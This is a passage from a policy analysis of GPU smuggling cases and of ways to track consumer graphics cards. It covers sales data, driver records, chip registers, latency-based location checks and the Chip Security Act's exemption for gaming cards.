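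In October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of another small California company, EarthMade Computer. The Department of Justice accuses him of sending servers to China without licenses (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Payment and shipping records are again central to the case. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that EarthMade received over $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months. An alleged accomplice later told a Malaysian official that the 27 servers in one sale had gone to a buyer in China.

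*RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named* (Connor, 2026) links both gaming cards to the EarthMade case. But the RTX 5090 went on sale in January 2025, after the alleged shipments of 2023–2024, so the link doesn't show that EarthMade exported any RTX 5090s.

There seems to be no public count of the gaming cards in either case, so the table below gives estimates of the total number of GPUs instead. Most of these assume a price of $35,000 per GPU, including its share of the server. That fits the EarthMade sale, in which 27 servers cost $7.6 million, or about $281,000 each.

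| Case | Hardware named | Value | Estimated GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | H100, RTX 4090 | tens of millions of dollars | about 800 in one $28.4 million invoice |
| EarthMade | servers; RTX 4090 and 5090 mentioned | over $300 million | about 8,500 |
| Hao Global | H100, H200 | at least $160 million | about 4,600 |
| Supermicro co-founder and two others | servers with Nvidia AI chips | $2.5 billion | 50,000 to 70,000 |
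| Malaysian customs seizure | AI chips in 30 servers | $12 million | about 240, at eight per server |

The Hao Global figures come from Axios' *DOJ* (2025), which reports that Hao Global's owner pleaded guilty and that authorities seized more than $50 million in GPUs in a wider investigation. Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* reports the Supermicro charges, and Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports the Malaysian seizure. The Supermicro range allows for newer chips, which cost more.

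Together, these cases total 85,000 to 145,000 H100-equivalents, less than half the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 to 1.6 million for smuggled chips in China. Either the estimate is too high or most diversions haven't led to a public case.

Journalists have uncovered some of the trade without access to official files. GamersNexus spoke to middlemen, users and repairers in Asia, where it found restricted GPUs on open sale. *$4.6 billion NVIDIA importer linked to supply network* (Connor, 2026) covers a report that connected one very large importer to a network supplying China, partly through universities. Neither investigation gives enough information to count the gaming cards in Chinese data centers.

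Manufacturers can also act on their own records. Nvidia reportedly cut its list of authorized customers in Asia and sent inspectors to check that businesses were genuine (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*). Nearly three months later, US officials still saw gaps in the company's checks, according to Dent (2026) in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*.

### How many diverted cards would stand out

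Sales totals might reveal a diversion that nobody noticed in individual invoices, but only an enormous one, because the worldwide market for gaming cards fluctuates so much.

Sales of about 45 million cards a year average about 11.2 million a quarter. If the 10% changes in the second and third quarters of 2026 were normal, the usual change is about 1.1 million cards. An analyst who investigated only changes at least twice that large would not investigate until 2.2 million cards in a quarter were unexplained. At the 60 teraFLOP/s per card assumed earlier for new cards, 2.2 million cards would have the same combined peak speed as about 130,000 H100s.

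Yearly totals also vary widely. They fell 23% in 2022 and rose 29% in 2025, so a few million extra cards spread over a year could easily be mistaken for stronger demand.

For comparison, about 20,000 RTX 5090s could cross the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days under ideal conditions. The next table shows how much buying them would stand out in more detailed data. It assumes that RTX 5090s make up 2% of shipments and that one country buys 5% of them.

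| Sales data | Cards in a normal quarter | Twice a 10% swing | 20,000 cards as a share of the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, worldwide | 11.2 million | 2.2 million | 0.2% |
| RTX 5090, worldwide | 224,000 | 45,000 | 9% |
| RTX 5090, one country | 11,200 | 2,200 | 179% |

Sales in a small market probably vary by much more than 10% from quarter to quarter. But even if the normal swing in that country were 50%, the purchase would stand out. Nvidia and its distributors should be able to break down sales by model and country, but the public shipment totals don't.

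A bulk order is even easier to see. At the US price of about $7,000 that TechSpot reports, 20,000 RTX 5090s would cost $140 million, and any distributor would recognize that this was not a gamer's order. But even an extreme version of the EarthMade case would barely change the total number of cards shipped worldwide. If the full $300 million had gone to RTX 4090s at $2,000 each, it would have bought 150,000 cards, or 0.3% of a year's shipments.

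Shipment totals can also miss diversion when cards are scarce, because a diverted card may be one that a gamer would otherwise have bought. The number shipped then stays the same.

### Regional mismatches, shortages and prices

The regional mix of the Steam survey is too unstable to show whether a region bought far more cards than its gamers appear to use, a gap that might point to other uses or to exports. An analyst who used the survey's Chinese-language share to allocate a year's shipments among regions would have raised China's expected total by about 3.1 million cards between August and September 2026.

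Comparing individual card models would work better. US rules restrict the standard RTX 5090 in China, so a large number of them on Chinese gamers' PCs would suggest unlicensed imports. Only Valve could check this, because it publishes no regional breakdown of cards, and its survey would have to distinguish the standard card from the Chinese versions. The method would also miss cards used only to train AI models, since nobody would run Steam on them.

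Shortages are weak evidence of diversion because they have many possible causes. Peddie, for example, explained the drop of about 1.2 million cards in the third quarter of 2026 without citing diversion.

Price gaps show where someone could profit from moving cards, but not whether anyone did. TechSpot notes that a whole PC with an RTX 5090 often costs less than the card alone, which suggests strong demand for separate cards but doesn't identify the buyers. A small price gap between countries is also hard to interpret. It could mean there was little trade, or that traders moved enough cards to the more expensive country to bring the prices together.

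### Drivers, accounts and game platforms

Some companies receive data about a card long after its sale. Graphics cards need driver software, and when a PC downloads an update from Nvidia, the company receives the PC's internet address and usually the card's model. An internet address typically identifies a country and often a city. To get a street address, an investigator has to ask the internet provider which customer was using that internet address at the time.

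Nvidia's coverage is incomplete because its current app for gaming cards doesn't require an account, and many PCs get their drivers through Windows or a Linux distributor instead. For users who have an account, Nvidia may also have a name and email address. Game platforms often have more information. Steam, for example, has customers' payment details and login addresses, and it collects hardware data from those who agree to take part in its survey.

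None of these records shows what a card is computing. A PC that downloads a driver on Monday and logs in to a game on Friday could have trained a model every night in between. The records are better evidence of which city a card was in on a given day.

In the EU, internet addresses and device numbers generally count as personal data when a company can link them to a person. The General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for sharing them and limits their use for new purposes. A company can answer a lawful request about a particular suspect, but sending a regulator a continuous list of everyone's graphics cards would almost certainly require a new law. Separate EU rules require consent before a company reads information from someone's device, unless it needs the information to provide a service the person asked for.

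The United States has no general federal privacy law of this kind. Investigators can often obtain a customer's name and login addresses with a subpoena. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a phone's location history from its carrier. It is unclear whether that reasoning would protect records of a long series of driver downloads.

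American investigators would have the most trouble getting sales records stored in China, which are the ones export cases need most. Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored there to foreign police or courts without the government's approval.

### Finding a buyer is easier than finding a run

With cooperation from manufacturers and distributors, a regulator could get a good count of new cards by country, model and sales channel. It could also list the largest buyers and often get installation addresses for small servers. It couldn't list where the 250 million gaming GPUs are today. For most of them, it could at best identify the shop or first buyer, and that would take a separate inquiry for each card.

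The speed of enforcement also matters. The alleged EarthMade shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, but the arrest came in October 2026. If those 8,500 GPUs were H100s, together they could have reached 10^25 FLOP in about five weeks.

All of these methods also depend on someone acquiring hardware. A volunteer run uses cards that people bought years earlier to play games, so even a run with 100,000 owners would create no bulk order, customs entry or unusual regional total.

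## Whether consumer cards could be registered or located

Sales records usually identify only a card's first buyer. A government could find out where cards are now by making owners register them or by having the cards help prove their location. Researchers and lawmakers developed both ideas to stop the smuggling of data-center chips. The US bill closest to becoming law exempts gaming cards.

### A register that follows the chip

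In 2023, policy researchers Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed a register of AI chips that would record each chip's owner and every change of ownership. Unlike sales records, it would stay up to date after resales, as long as people reported them.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends that one body keep track of where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. That body could be the Bureau of Industry and Security, the chip's designer or a trusted third party. Otherwise the record would depend on each new owner's willingness to report.

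Whether a register included gaming cards would depend on its definition of an AI chip. A definition based on US export codes would include the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, but one limited to data-center products would exclude all gaming cards.

Home users would also be harder to track than companies. If owners eventually resold half of all gaming cards and a third of those sellers didn't report it, about one registry entry in six would name the wrong person by the end of the cards' lives.

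### Timing a chip's replies

A location check can use the time a chip takes to answer a message. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a reply comes back within one millisecond, the signal has traveled at most 200 km in total, so the chip is at most 100 km away:

maximum distance in km ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how to locate a chip. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a challenge over an encrypted connection. The chip signs its reply with a private key that no other chip has, and the server measures the delay. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, which defines a circle around the server. Several landmarks do the same, and the chip must be somewhere in the area where their circles overlap.

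Suppose a chip should be in Malaysia and a server in Kuala Lumpur gets its reply in 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 500 km of the server, so it can't be on China's Hainan island, about 1,900 km away, where a reply would take at least 19 milliseconds. But it could be in Singapore, about 300 km away. Grunewald writes in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away".

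Congestion and indirect routes make replies slower, so a chip usually looks farther away than it is. A slow reply therefore doesn't prove that someone has moved the chip. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a restricted country whenever the timing can't rule that out.

Some satellite and private connections are faster than the ordinary internet, which could make a chip look closer than it is. A cautious regulator could use the speed of light in a vacuum instead, which raises the limit from 100 km to 150 km per millisecond.

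The check also has to establish which chip replied. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* notes that advanced chips can already prove their identity with a cryptographic key and that developers have demonstrated timing checks on H100s. But someone with physical access might extract the key and put it on another chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by small quirks in its hardware instead. Their method recognized up to 100% of GPUs in small tests, which is promising but weak evidence of how well it would work with millions.

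The equipment needn't be expensive. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research indicating that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a think-tank study, estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET, however, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial".

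### A country, not a house

A timing check can at best locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km), according to a CSET estimate in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle of that radius around central London contains nearly all of Greater London, which has about 9 million people. At the world average of one gaming GPU for every 33 people, those people would own about 270,000 gaming GPUs.

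The circle of possible locations would be much larger for most home PCs. Wi-Fi, a modem and the provider's local network can easily add 10 milliseconds, which adds 1,000 km to the maximum distance. Timing from a server in Brussels might then not show whether a card was in Belgium, France or Poland.

For a card in a home, the PC's internet address is often more informative than timing, but timing is harder to fake. IAPS considers timing precise enough for export control, where the question is usually whether a chip has left the country it was sold to.

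### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. The bill's original text (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) based its scope on the export codes for advanced chips, so it would apparently have covered exported RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Representative Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version offered in June for the annual defense bill, leaves out gaming cards. It requires no security mechanisms for exported products that are "not designed or marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use".

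The bill would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a way of detecting diversion of the chips it does cover. The options include on-site audits, regular confirmations from trusted companies, and timing checks. The department couldn't use the bill to require a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or a location check that needed changes to the hardware.

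The department could also keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user, in effect a register of chips abroad. The gaming exemption applies only to the security mechanisms, so if exported RTX 5090s still counted as covered products, the department might be able to include them.

None of the requirements apply to chips inside the United States, so a small American firm's H100 server would not be covered. A German firm's server would be covered if it arrived or changed hands after the rules took effect.

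Workstation cards are a harder case because Nvidia sells both desktop and server versions of the RTX PRO 6000, and a desktop version could still end up in a cluster. The same problem arises with export licenses. Another *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026) uses the existing speed limit of 4,800 TPP but excludes products "not designed or marketed for use in a data center".

As of December 4, 2026, the Chip Security Act wasn't law. The day before, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had agreed to add it to the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for over half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that leaders expected to release the final text within days. The exemption for gaming cards could still change.

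Some critics find the bill weak even for data-center chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's version mentions "periodic" audits, which don't have to be random or at short notice. Rehman, who has no legal background, also thinks the deadlines are too long.

### What Nvidia has built and opposed

In August 2025, Nvidia opposed proposals for remote shutdown. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025), the company wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use these features too.

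Nvidia's position on location checks has been less clear. In March 2026, its trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could track its chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster has nothing from them in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment.

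On November 30, Nvidia announced that AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software uses server data and communication delays to judge whether GPUs are where they should be. It already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026), or about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, which doesn't apply to gamers or to small firms that run their own servers.

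### The case for covering gaming cards

The world's gaming cards have about as much combined peak training speed as 10 million H100s, and the difference between gaming and AI products is partly marketing. The RTX 5090, for example, uses the same chip as the professional RTX PRO 6000 and is fast enough to need an export license for China.

O'Gara and colleagues report that some customers have bought large numbers of gaming cards and connected them for AI training, against Nvidia's terms of service. Rules that exempt cards Nvidia markets for gaming would not cover such a cluster.

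Better methods of decentralised training would also make more hardware relevant. O'Gara and colleagues expect these methods to undermine checks on how chips are connected or what they compute, but to affect location checks less, which work on one chip at a time.

The volume of messages wouldn't be an obstacle. If three landmarks each checked all 250 million gaming GPUs once a day, they would send about 8,700 challenges per second in total, or about 17 per second from each of 500 servers.

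### The case against

Following up on the results would be much harder. CSET's proposed system uses physical inspections to investigate suspicious replies. If 1% of gaming GPUs failed a check because of a slow connection, a holiday abroad or a PC left switched off, inspectors would have 2.5 million cards to investigate.

Manufacturers ship about 45 million gaming cards a year, mostly for people with no interest in training AI, and a register would need a name and address for each card. Rules for data-center chips affect far fewer people. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. Shavit had already advised against monitoring consumer cards on privacy grounds, as had Sastry and colleagues, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that widening the scope of monitoring would make the privacy problem worse.

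Location features could also give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. The bill's ban on kill switches reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, since attackers could still exploit a flaw in the location software. Home PCs would be especially exposed because many owners are slow to install updates.

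Existing cards would also be difficult to register or locate. AI Frontiers quotes a former Intel firmware engineer who thinks Nvidia could add timing checks to its AI chips with a modest software update. Owners of gaming cards would have to install such an update themselves, and no update can add secure storage for a private key to a card built without it.

Neither a register nor a location check would reveal a volunteer run. A location check can detect a chip that has moved, but a volunteer's card stays at home, where the register would place it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* similarly argues that the location of a GPU in a data center doesn't show who is using it or for what.

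In the middle case for recruitment, a run uses 110,000 of the 250 million cards. Even a perfect register would therefore list about 2,300 cards for every one in the run, without showing which ones were in it. If such runs are limited mainly by the number of willing owners, a list of all owners adds little.

### Covering only some cards

A narrower rule could cover only the fastest cards, those with the most memory, bulk purchases or new sales. The next table gives estimates of how many cards each option would cover.

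| Rule | Cards covered | Share of gaming GPUs' total speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 TPP or more | about 4 million | about 8% |
| 24 GB of memory or more | about 6 million | about 9% |
| 16 GB of memory or more | 55 million | 42% |
| Purchases of 100 cards or more | perhaps 900,000 a year | under 1% added each year |
| All new cards | about 45 million a year | more than half after four years |

The first row covers RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s. The three popular 24 GB models were in 1.4% of Steam machines in September, so at most 2.8 million Steam machines had an RTX 4090. If RTX 5090s made up 2% of shipments since the start of 2025, they add another 1.6 million cards. The second row adds these RTX 5090s to the 4.6 million Steam machines with 24 GB.

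A registration rule for only the fastest cards would be fairly easy to administer, since it would cover less than 2% of the stock and use an existing legal limit. But it would leave out more than 90% of the computing power. One of the cards left out, the RTX 5070, is in about 7.3 million Steam machines, and 69,000 of those cards could reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days under ideal conditions. Lowering the limit to 16 GB of memory would cover much more computing power but would require registering tens of millions of gamers.

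Recording bulk purchases would intrude least on ordinary owners. In 90 days at 30% utilization, 100 RTX 5090s could do about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, half the EU's lower threshold. A rule that started at 100 cards per end user per year would therefore cover anyone buying enough new cards for a large run. If such buyers, including internet cafés and hosting companies but not shops, take 2% of sales, which is the assumption used in the table, there would be at most 9,000 of them a year, few enough for an agency to check. The rule wouldn't affect volunteers, who already own their cards.

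A rule for all new cards would work slowly because cards sold earlier would stay in use. If every card lasts six years, half of these older cards will be out of use after three. If owners instead retire cards at an even rate over ten years, the share of older cards left after t years is (1 − t/10)^2, which also falls to half after about three years. Their combined computing speed would take nearly four years to halve, because the slowest cards are retired first. A long sales slump would delay this further.

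New hardware features would take longer still. Ansari cites an estimate that developing a meter to count a chip's operations would take 18 months to four years. If work began now and Nvidia put the meter in every gaming card as soon as it was ready, the first cards with meters would ship between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. About 125 million cards without a meter would still be in use three years later.
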